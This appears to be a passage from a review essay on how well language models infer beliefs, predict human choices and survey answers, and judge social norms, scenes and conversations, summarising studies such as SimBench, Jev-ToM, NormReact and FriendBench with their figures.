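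*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on about 11,000 questions from nine published benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, averaged 70.9%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, averaged 71.6%. On the HiToM questions, the newer model scored 64.9% and the older one 55.8%. The similar overall averages are surprising after almost three years of progress, and the result needs replicating. The models had to reply with only the label of an option, and any errors in the benchmarks' answer keys would limit every model's score. Still, the result suggests that average scores on these benchmarks can miss large differences in general capability.

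### From inference to action

A model may correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use this when predicting what they will do. SimpleToM, one of the nine benchmarks, has separate questions about a character's knowledge and behaviour. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will put the carton back. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.7% on the SimpleToM questions, about the same as guessing between the two options for each question.

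Chung and colleagues tried to close this gap for Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each. Jev predicted behaviour correctly in 65% of SimpleToM cases. Adding the related question about what the character knew, without an answer, raised this to 80.5%, and including Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. However, always adding the answer "no" worked equally well. Jev seems to have benefited more from a reminder that the character might not know something than from a correct answer for each case. The same additions made three of the four similar models tested less accurate across SimpleToM and a second benchmark.

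In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models create beliefs in characters instead of describing what the characters believed. A model could move objects, change their state and send characters in and out of rooms, but it could not talk to the characters. For example, to make Sally believe that the marble was in the basket when it was in the box, the model had to put the marble in the basket while she watched, send her out of the room, and then move the marble to the box. Some tasks combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about beliefs.

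Each of six models attempted 600 tasks. For comparison, the models also read finished stories in which the same goals had already been met, and answered questions about what the characters believed. To pass this version, a model had to answer every question correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
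| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The four stronger models were about equally good at answering questions, but GPT-5 was far better than the other three at acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions but lowest of the four on the actions. GPT-5 also succeeded by acting in 74 tasks where it had answered a question wrongly. A question-and-answer test would therefore have been a poor predictor of which model could bring about a belief.

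Acting also requires a plan that satisfies every goal at once, so the differences may reflect general planning ability as much as theory of mind. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to carry out tasks may have prepared GPT-5 better for this format.

The researchers also recruited 40 people, who did the tasks by dragging objects and characters around a screen. GPT-5 was the only model to outperform them, but its success varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, even though the tasks had the same structure. Both people and models did worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

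*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) studied a case where the other side has to interpret what it sees. Two agents controlled by the same model share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. The agents go wherever the model sends them and believe whatever they see. The first agent knows which box holds the reward. It has to guide the second agent there in the cooperative version and mislead it in the competitive one, using movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. After ten rounds, the box closer to the second agent opens.

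Yan and colleagues tested 11 models that process images as well as text, in 200 trials each. In half the trials, they instructed the first agent to take the other's beliefs into account. In a contest, an agent that considers its opponent's beliefs should lead it to the empty box, while one that doesn't will tend to walk towards the reward and reveal its location. The instruction made no reliable difference. Most models could not move and look in ways that pointed consistently to either box, and when the first agent did give clear signals, the second failed to follow them.

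Some of these failures have little to do with social understanding. Three models often left the second agent without a choice of box, and several others tended to choose the same box regardless of where the reward was. The task can be solved, since a system with a component built to represent the other agent's beliefs succeeded in every condition. But all 11 models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and Yan and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models.

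## Predicting how people answer and choose

Researchers call it behaviour simulation when a language model predicts a survey result or a choice in an experiment. The prediction is right if it matches what people said or did, even if they made a mistake, whereas the right answer to a theory-of-mind question follows from the story.

Suppose 100 people can each take £40 for certain or toss a coin for a chance to win £100. The coin toss has an expected value, or average payoff, of 0.5 × £100 + 0.5 × £0 = £50, so anyone who wants the highest average payoff should toss the coin. If 70 people take the £40, a model that predicts everyone will toss the coin will be wrong about those 70. The ideal prediction for the group is a distribution in which 70% take the £40 and 30% toss the coin.

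### Assuming that people are rational

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, compare several models of choices like this one. The best known is prospect theory, in which a gain of *x* has the value *x*^*α*. The number *α* is below 1, so doubling a prize less than doubles its value. The theory also replaces each probability *p* with a weight:

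*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / [*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*]^(1/*γ*)

Tversky and Kahneman, who developed the theory, estimated in 1992 that *α* is about 0.88 and *γ* about 0.61 for gains. With these values, the certain £40 is worth 40^0.88, or 25.7. The £100 prize is worth 57.5, but the 50% chance of winning it is weighted as 42%, so the coin toss is worth 24.2. This is less than 25.7, so a person who chooses this way takes the £40.

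Language models tend to predict choices that are closer to expected value than the ones people make. Liu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, which compared predictions from models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large record of human decisions. People make a similar mistake when they interpret someone else's choice, because they tend to assume it was made for good reasons. The models agreed closely with people on that task, so they had apparently learned people's explanations of behaviour better than the behaviour itself.

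A model can be good at arithmetic and still predict people's choices well. Zhu and colleagues trained a very small language model only on a million made-up calculations of the kind used to work out expected values. They then fitted its internal representations to people's choices between gambles. The fitted representations explained 70.8% of the variation in one large dataset, compared with 21.0% for the same network before training. Expected values are therefore useful for predicting people's choices, as long as human data show how far those choices depart from them.

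### How SimBench scores a prediction

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers to questions including gambles, moral dilemmas, personality tests and opinion surveys from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model had to predict what share of a group chose each option.

Let *P* be the distribution of people's answers, *Q* the model's prediction and *U* an even split between the options. The total variation distance (TVD) between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between them, option by option. The score is:

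*S* = 100 × [1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)]

In the coin example, the distance between people's answers and an even split is 0.2, which gives the following scores.

| Predicted to take £40 / toss the coin | Distance from 70/30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0 | 100 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.3 | −50 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.7 | −250 |

A model that correctly picks the majority's choice but predicts it for everyone does worse than one that knows nothing. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across each dataset, because the distance for a single question is zero when people split evenly.)

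Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. All the models are older than today's strongest systems.

The leading models predicted people's opinions and self-descriptions better than their choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. The models often did worse than assuming an even split of answers when predicting how people answer questions about manipulating others, how far they believe in conspiracies and how funny they find jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable assistants makes such answers harder to simulate.

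### Larger models, longer reasoning and assistant training

Larger models generally scored higher. Hu and colleagues describe the increase as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. Qwen2.5 models trained as assistants scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. In this family, the gain per doubling fell from about 10 points over the first range to about 3 over the second, whereas a log-linear trend would have kept it roughly constant.

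Longer reasoning made almost no difference in four comparisons.

| Model and change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, from low to high reasoning effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from no reasoning to up to 4,000 tokens | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1, from direct answers to step-by-step answers | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3, from direct answers to step-by-step answers | 32.89 | 33.16 |

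Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes predictions too rational, because people often choose by rules of thumb. This would fit the findings of Liu and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues did not test it directly. One could test it by checking whether the extra reasoning moves predictions towards the option with the highest expected value.

Assistant training had a larger effect, but whether it helped or hurt depended on how much people disagreed. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their assistant versions, measuring disagreement on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (answers are evenly spread). The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit disappeared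 at a disagreement of about 0.8, and the base models did better above that. The 70–30 split in the coin example has a disagreement of 0.88.

A plausible reason is that a base model learns to reproduce the full range of what people write, whereas assistant training rewards a single preferred answer. Hu and colleagues estimated that better instruction-following added 6.5 points on average and that the narrower range of answers subtracted 1.7.

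SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many academic subjects, and 0.48 with scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. This suggests that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on mathematical skill. But the comparison covered only eight models, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.70 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics. The data do not rule out that both benchmarks predict SimBench scores equally well.

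### What more training compute improves

Published models differ in design and training text as well as size. To separate these influences, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) uses 85 models that have the same design and were trained on text from the same web collection. They have between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, and the computing power used to train them varies a hundredfold.

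The researchers tested three kinds of prediction. The first was how demographic groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey. The second was what participants in psychology experiments chose next, given their earlier choices and rewards. These experiments come from Psych-101, a large collection that Binz and colleagues wrote out as text. The third was how individual Americans answered a survey in 2019, given their earlier answers, going back to 1986.

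If *C* is the training compute and *L* the prediction error, the results followed this pattern:

log *L* ≈ *α* + *β* log *C*

*β* is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same proportion. If *β* were −0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 21%. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the models' error on the psychology experiments, 88% on the long-running survey and 85% on the World Values Survey. Nobody had trained these models specifically to simulate people, so they must have learned to do so from ordinary web text.

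The 85 models are too small to be very useful, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see how lower error translates into correct predictions. On the long-running survey, the best model predicted 65% of answers correctly, and the researchers estimate that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute.

Results varied more across the psychology experiments. In many of them, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. In one experiment, where the payouts were steady and unrelated, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and about 40 times more compute might raise this to 90%. But Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve performance on at least a third of the behavioural tasks. In one of these, another slot-machine experiment, the payouts were related, so learning about one machine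 could help a player guess about others. Extra compute did not help there, perhaps because people and models generalise from one machine to another in different ways.

For seven of the other tasks, lower error did not reliably go with more correct predictions. This is weaker evidence that progress has stopped. If a person picks option A 60% of the time, a model that lowers its estimate of that probability from 90% to 60% has improved a great deal, but its best guess is still A.

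Ziems and colleagues then trained seven of the models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Larger models did significantly better on only one of the five tasks where scale had helped least, an experiment in which people differed in their patience for rewards. Scale still helped on two tasks where it had helped before. A lack of examples therefore doesn't fully explain the poor results, although much larger models might behave differently.

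### Data as against reasoning

General ability also mattered much more for simulating some populations than others. Ziems and colleagues combined the 35 models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into a single measure, similar to the general factor in psychology. This measure explained 60% of the variation in how well the models simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis.

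The researchers suspected a shortage of training text about some places, so they counted how often the names of each country's or territory's ten largest metropolitan areas appeared in a sample of web text. The more often these names appeared, the more strongly general ability correlated with simulation quality (rank correlation 0.8). City names are a rough measure, and the comparison covered only 17 places. Still, the explanation makes sense, because a model trained on very little text about Pakistan cannot work out by reasoning alone what share of Pakistanis trust the police.

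Even for Canadians, some general tests predicted simulation quality better than others. It correlated at 0.78 and 0.73 with two tests of everyday common sense, but only at 0.42 with a test of multi-step reasoning and 0.38 with programming. As with SimBench, the results suggest that knowing about people and everyday life helps more than formal reasoning does.

Models may still improve for Pakistan and Myanmar, despite the low figures there. Among the 85 controlled models, more compute also reduced the error for Myanmar, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that it could approach zero with 83 times more compute. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed amount of error. In the formula above, each increase removes a fixed proportion, so the error never reaches zero.

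All 120 models in the study were base models, and every task had a fixed list of answers. The study therefore cannot show how extended reasoning, assistant training or access to a search engine would change its results, or how well models predict what people will say in conversation.

### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train a large model directly on human choices, as Binz and colleagues (2025) did with Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Its training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments and more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than established psychological models did, and did well on some altered or new experiments.

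Centaur has performed less well in tests further from its training. It scored 8.54 on SimBench, better than the base model it came from, but the ordinary assistant version of the same model scored 16.56. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement, whereas assistant training helped mainly on questions where people agree. A simulator that combined these strengths might do better than either model.

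Ziems and colleagues cite Bowers and colleagues (2025), who object that language models often exceed the limits of human thought. Most people can repeat back only about seven random digits. A model that repeated hundreds without a mistake might still predict choices in many experiments, but it could not explain how human memory shapes those choices. The objection is stronger against Centaur as a theory of the mind than as a tool for predicting choices.

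### Groups and individuals

A good prediction for a group can be a poor one for its members. In the coin example, a model could predict the £40 for 70 people picked at random and the coin for the other 30. It would get the group's split exactly right but match only about 58% of individuals. Predicting the £40 for everyone would match 70% of individuals but get the split wrong.

Even group predictions remain unreliable with a newer model. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 detailed profiles of simulated Americans and had it answer questions from three surveys carried out between January and April 2026. The results differed from the real surveys' results by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was 16 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 15 for Black adults.

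Many errors followed stereotypes. Claude predicted that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 42%. It predicted that 86% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic would call billionaires' fortunes bad for the country, compared with 45% in the survey. It also sometimes understated strong feelings, predicting that 9% of the same group viewed Israel very unfavourably, when 44% did. Pew Research Center used a low reasoning setting. More reasoning might have helped, though the SimBench comparisons give little reason to expect it.

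### Digital twins

More information about each person might overcome such stereotypes. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by simulating specific people. To create these "digital twins", they gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. They then ran 19 new studies on about 1,800 people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how likely a person was to share a news article.

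The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also correlated the two sets of answers to see whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
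|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but random answers reached 0.629. Adding hundreds of facts about each person to the 14 demographic ones barely raised accuracy, though it did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who answer 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is off by the same amount but puts the two people in the right order. The correlation was still only 0.197, which means that the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

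The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented.

The model still predicted rational behaviour despite all the personal data, which included people's own mistakes on reasoning tests. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and chose the logically better answer more often than people did. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. They strongly favoured a preselected option in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. Descriptions of the famous experiment were probably in the model's training data, so success on classic studies is weak evidence that a model can predict behaviour in new ones.

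Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off gave the best results overall, with a correlation of 0.232. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT, perhaps because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because the questions differed from its training data.

A project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each reported much better results. Its simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would match 68%. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), a paper from this project, reports that simulations built from people's own accounts agreed with those people 70–73% of the time, more often than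 they agreed with the base model. Simulations built from short persona descriptions relied heavily on stereotypes, as Peng and colleagues' twins had.

The two sets of results are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview project calculated correlations across the questions each person answered. Some answers are popular with nearly everyone, so a model can score well on that measure with little information about the individual. They also could not check how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions.

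A person's current opinion on a subject may be the most useful fact for predicting their answer. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics and say whether their views had changed. When given each person's starting opinion, five of six models showed no consistent bias in predicting the new one, though some made much larger individual errors than others. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable without realistic starting opinions.

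### What counts as better than guessing

In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* (Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026), 1,511 people in Serbia looked at 56 posts and chose whether to like, dislike, comment on or share each one, or not to react. The researchers gave 27 models a description of each participant and asked them to predict that participant's reactions.

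The models matched 70.7% of reactions on average. But the researchers counted each of the five options separately, and most people leave most options unselected. Only 2.8% of responses included a share, for example, so predicting that nobody will share anything is right 97.2% of the time. Predicting "not selected" for every option would score 79.3%, which is higher than the models' average.

That baseline is slightly unfair because nobody could give such a response, as a participant who selects none of the other options has to select "no reaction". But predicting a like and nothing else for every post would score 76.9%, based on the frequencies Bojić and colleagues report. The best of the 27 models, Grok 3 Mini, scored 76.3%.

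A second study used only cases where a person had liked or disliked a post, and four models had to predict which. GPT-5.2 was right 67.0% of the time. Always predicting a like would have been right 69.7% of the time but would have missed every dislike. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 61.5% of dislikes and 69.4% of likes. A better measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for any strategy that ignores the person and the post. GPT-5.2 scored about 0.29, so it had some ability to predict reactions. Grok 3 Mini, the best model in the first study, scored only 0.12.

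A simple statistical program that used the words in the posts and the descriptions of people scored 0.36. It was trained on some of the participants' own likes and dislikes, while the language models were given none. This shows that a small amount of relevant human data can improve predictions more than a far more capable model can. Bojić and colleagues take the score as a sign that the language models also relied on the text and were not simulating individuals, but the comparison does not establish that because of the difference in data.

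More detailed descriptions barely helped here either. In the first study, accuracy rose from 69.6% with basic demographic facts to 71.5% with a full profile. In the second, the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points for the two best models.

### Predicting the response to a chosen action

A system that negotiates with someone needs to predict how that person will respond to each thing it might say. Records of past behaviour can mislead it. For example, people may make concessions when they already expect to reach a deal, so concessions and deals will often occur together even if conceding doesn't make a deal more likely. A system that learned from these records might make concessions that bring it no benefit.

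The two predictions differ mathematically. If *h* is the conversation so far, *a* the next move and *Y* the other person's response, records give *P*(*Y* | *h*, *a*), the probability of the response when someone happened to make that move. To choose a move, the system needs *P*(*Y* | *h*, do(*a*)), the probability of the response if it makes the move itself.

*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) examined 113 works on systems that model other agents. Of the 106 works with an evaluation it could classify, only two, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots, checked a forecast against a real person's response to an action the system or the experimenters had chosen. None of the 25 works on language models did so. The Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues did not count because its human model predicted a person's next action from only the state of the game, not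 the program's proposed move. Jiang and Wang warn that their sample may not represent the whole field.

In one proposed experiment, a model would forecast how a person will respond to each of two messages, one that makes a concession and one that repeats the offer with a reason. The researchers would then send one of the messages at random and compare the forecast with the reply. A more accurate forecast might still not lead to better decisions. In the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners' responses more accurately led to a less effective teaching strategy.

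## Judging social norms, scenes and conversations

To predict how someone will react to a concession, a negotiator has to know what it will mean to them, which depends on the setting. Contextual understanding is the ability to interpret an act based on who is present, what their relationship is and what usually happens between them.

When a woman reaches across a restaurant table and eats a chip from a man's plate, his reaction depends on their relationship. If they are married, he may not notice. On a first date, he may think she is flirting, or that she has bad manners. If he is a client she met an hour ago, he will probably find it odd, and if she is a stranger from another table, he may call the waiter. Habit matters too. If his wife always takes his chips, he may wonder what is wrong on an evening when she doesn't.

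Other people's reactions also depend on their relationship to the woman. Her sister can tell her to order her own chips. A colleague is more likely to say nothing at the time and mention it at the office the next day. A stranger at the next table may think worse of her than either of them does and still do nothing.

### Who objects when someone breaks a norm

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' expectations about how people react to norm violations. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear. The study was limited to American norms. Each of 871 people read three violations and said what the offender and any observers would feel, and what the observers would do and should do. The observers were family and close friends, looser acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers.

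People expected more distant observers to feel more hostility but do less about it. Verbal or physical confrontation made up 35% of the responses they expected from family and close friends, 12.5% from acquaintances and 8% from strangers. Across the same three groups, the share of expected responses that involved doing nothing rose from 22% to 38% to 60%. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 47% of the emotions people expected in family and close friends, and 65% in strangers.

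GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models answered the same survey. They often predicted punishment where people expected nobody to act. The open models made the largest errors, overestimating anger by up to 27% and gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. The three commercial models overestimated contempt among acquaintances and strangers by up to 18%. When asked what observers should do, people still favoured restraint, but the models' answers shifted from gossip to confronting the offender.

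The open models also rated the acts themselves as more wrong than people did, which may explain part of their error. It cannot explain the commercial models' errors, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them less wrong. The models also underestimated the milder reaction of shame and guilt among family and close friends. People expected these to make up about 19% of that group's emotions, as when a mother is embarrassed by her son's rudeness and apologises for him, while the models expected 4% to 11%.

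To measure agreement, the researchers reduced each case to whether an observer would punish the offender at all. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases where people expected punishment without also predicting it in many others. The average score for what observers would do fell from 0.80 for close observers to 0.70 for acquaintances and 0.48 for strangers. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.69 and 0.56 for the first two groups, so the size of the fall is uncertain.)

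A fall like this can occur even if a model understands every group equally badly. If people expect punishment in a share *p* of cases, a model that always predicts punishment has an F1 score of 2*p* / (1 + *p*). If every response except doing nothing counts as punishment, *p* is roughly 0.78, 0.62 and 0.40 for the three groups, which gives scores of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.57. The lower agreement about strangers may therefore mean only that the models adjusted too little for social distance. The commercial models and one open model did adjust somewhat, predicting more inaction by strangers.

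Nobody observed how people react to these violations. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others punish, so the models may be further from actual behaviour than from the survey answers. The researchers suggest that online text contains too much outrage, or that developers train models to give decisive moral answers, but they tested neither explanation.

### Recognising what is happening in a video

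The NormReact descriptions state what someone did, but an observer in the room has to see it. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied this in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), using 250 three-second videos of everyday social situations. At least ten people rated each video on features such as whether the people in it were communicating. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings with more than 350 models. These were 348 image models, eight video models and some language models, which read one-sentence descriptions of the videos that other people had written.

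A neural network converts each video or sentence into a long list of numbers. The researchers used 200 of the videos to find the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicted each rating, then tested it on the other 50. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for the language model and the image model with the highest overall averages.

| Feature | Language model | Image model |
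|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| People facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| People communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| People acting together | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Image models were best at judging space and position. For every social or emotional feature, the best model was a language model, though for pleasantness it was a different one from the one in the table. No video model reached the top 30 overall.

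The language models had considerable help because a person had already watched each video and written down "the actions and interactions" in it. If that person wrote that two people were talking, they had already judged that the two were communicating. Shuffling the words in the descriptions barely affected most predictions, so the models seem to have relied more on individual words than on sentence structure. The larger language models did not do best on most features.

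Garcia and colleagues also used the models to predict brain activity in four people who watched the videos. The language models were not the best predictors in any region. Video models had a clear advantage in several areas that respond to movement and bodies. In one motion-sensitive area, a leading video model reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with about 0.25 for the best image models. No single type of model therefore best matched both people's judgements and their brain activity.

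Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, later tested newer video models on the same videos. They showed 245 people three videos at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and used the answers to work out how similar people found each pair. The best language model, again given descriptions of the videos, explained 13.4% of the variation in similarity. An older video model, X3D-M, explained 12.4%, but two versions of the newer V-JEPA 2.1 explained only 5.8% and 8.6%. Random variation in people's answers limits any model to about 21.3%.

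The researchers then adjusted less than 2% of the parameters of several models to fit people's answers about 200 of the videos. On the other 50, V-JEPA 2 explained 17.2% of the variation, more than the best language model, and the smaller version of V-JEPA 2.1 rose from 5.8% to 16.5%. When the researchers instead trained the smaller V-JEPA 2.1 to copy the language model's judgements, it reached only 12.3%, so the human answers contained information that the written descriptions did not. In animations of moving shapes, which contain no faces or bodies, training on human answers also raised accuracy at recognising how two shapes were interacting from 55% to 81%, close to the 83% agreement among people. As with Maia in chess, training on a modest amount of human data brought improvements that a newer general design had not.

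General models that accept sound and video can now answer questions about a scene directly. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 26 of these models on 20-second clips of two people discussing questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. The two people already knew each other in half of the 96 clips and had just met in the other half. The table gives the percentage of clips judged correctly, and the best model varies from row to row.

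| Available information | Average person | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Sound | 56.3 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Sound and picture | 60.9 | 71.9 | 66.7 |

None of the differences between the best model and the majority vote is statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the best of many will have ranked first partly by luck. Only three results, all from Google models, were individually better than guessing.

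People did better when they could see the speakers as well as hear them, but the best model score did not change. The best video model tended to answer "strangers". It correctly identified 91.7% of the pairs who were strangers but only 41.7% of those who knew each other, while the majority vote correctly identified 74.5% and 70.2%, respectively.

The gap was larger when only movement was visible. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) used videos in which people appear only as moving dots. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified about 50% of the social interactions and Claude Opus 4.1 about 29%, compared with about 96.5% for the study's only two human viewers.

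### Analysing a conversation and answering it

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) tests how well models understand a conversation and reply to it. It uses 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each ending in a message that is difficult to answer, such as a hint, a sarcastic remark or a test of commitment. Eight models wrote one reply without any analysis and another after analysing the other person's motive, the reason behind it and their emotion, then choosing an aim and a strategy. A graduate student with a background in psychology, the study's "human expert", did the same.

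Three annotators scored each part of the analysis and each reply as 0, 5 or 10. They also chose the better of the two replies. In the table, the analysis score is the average of the scores for its five parts.

| | Analysis | Reply without analysis | Reply after analysis | Reply after analysis preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 5.94 | 5.73 | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8 | 5.37 | 5.07 | 31.2% |
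| Claude Opus 4 | 7.7 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.54 | 5.07 | 48.6% |
| Human expert | 6.6 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 43.4% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 4.5 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 33.1% |

Gemini and the two Claude models analysed the conversations better than the expert but wrote worse replies. GPT-4o's analysis was about as good as the expert's, yet its direct replies scored almost two points lower. Doubao, a ByteDance model designed to play characters, had by far the worst analysis but wrote better direct replies than GPT-4o.

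The scoring may exaggerate the models' lead in analysis. Full marks required deep insight, and the models wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the single expert. The standard for replies is also debatable. A polite, fluent reply earned only 5 points if it was defensive, and 10 points required taking control of the conversation and showing personal charm. No real conversation partner received any of the replies, so the scores reflect what the annotators considered skilful.

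Huang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step analysis makes replies worse, but the evidence is mixed. The annotators preferred the direct reply more often for all eight models and the expert. However, average scores rose after analysis for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 Max and, very slightly, Claude Opus 4.

Some of the harm may come from poor analysis. In a smaller test of 100 conversations per model, the researchers left out one part of the analysis at a time. Doubao 1.5, which had scored only 2.63 for identifying motives, improved its replies from 4.32 to 5.91 when it skipped that part. A sound plan can also lead to a clumsy reply. In one case, a model decided to "shift the topic" away from a request for a call, took this literally and abruptly changed the subject. Its direct reply instead moved the conversation towards light companionship.

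The models were worst at analysing messages with implicit meaning, as in euphemism, sarcasm and deliberate vagueness. They did better when the other person openly challenged or tested them.

Models can also fail to notice that a conversation has gone wrong. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, gave 18 models excerpts from about 400 videos of people talking to a small tabletop robot. The best model could tell whether the robot had made a social error 55% of the time, compared with 77% for a person and 50% for guessing. When the researchers told the models there had been an error and offered five corrections, the best model, a version of GPT-4o that had first seen some worked examples, chose correctly 48% of the time, close to the human 54%. None of the models is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the images they received may have missed brief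 pauses and glances.

### Dreyfus and Collins on what calculation leaves out

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that no program could achieve everyday understanding by applying rules to facts. Countless facts are true of the couple in the restaurant, but only a few affect what the stolen chip means. A program needs a rule to select those few, such as that married people may share food. But that rule may fail if the couple are getting divorced, so the program needs a second rule for when to apply the first. The second rule will have exceptions too, and so will every rule added to handle them.

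Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from a list of neutral facts. They have bodies, needs and habits, and they have learned from long experience to respond to what matters without first working it out. He and his brother Stuart later described expertise in the same way, as a progression from following rules to seeing what a situation requires.

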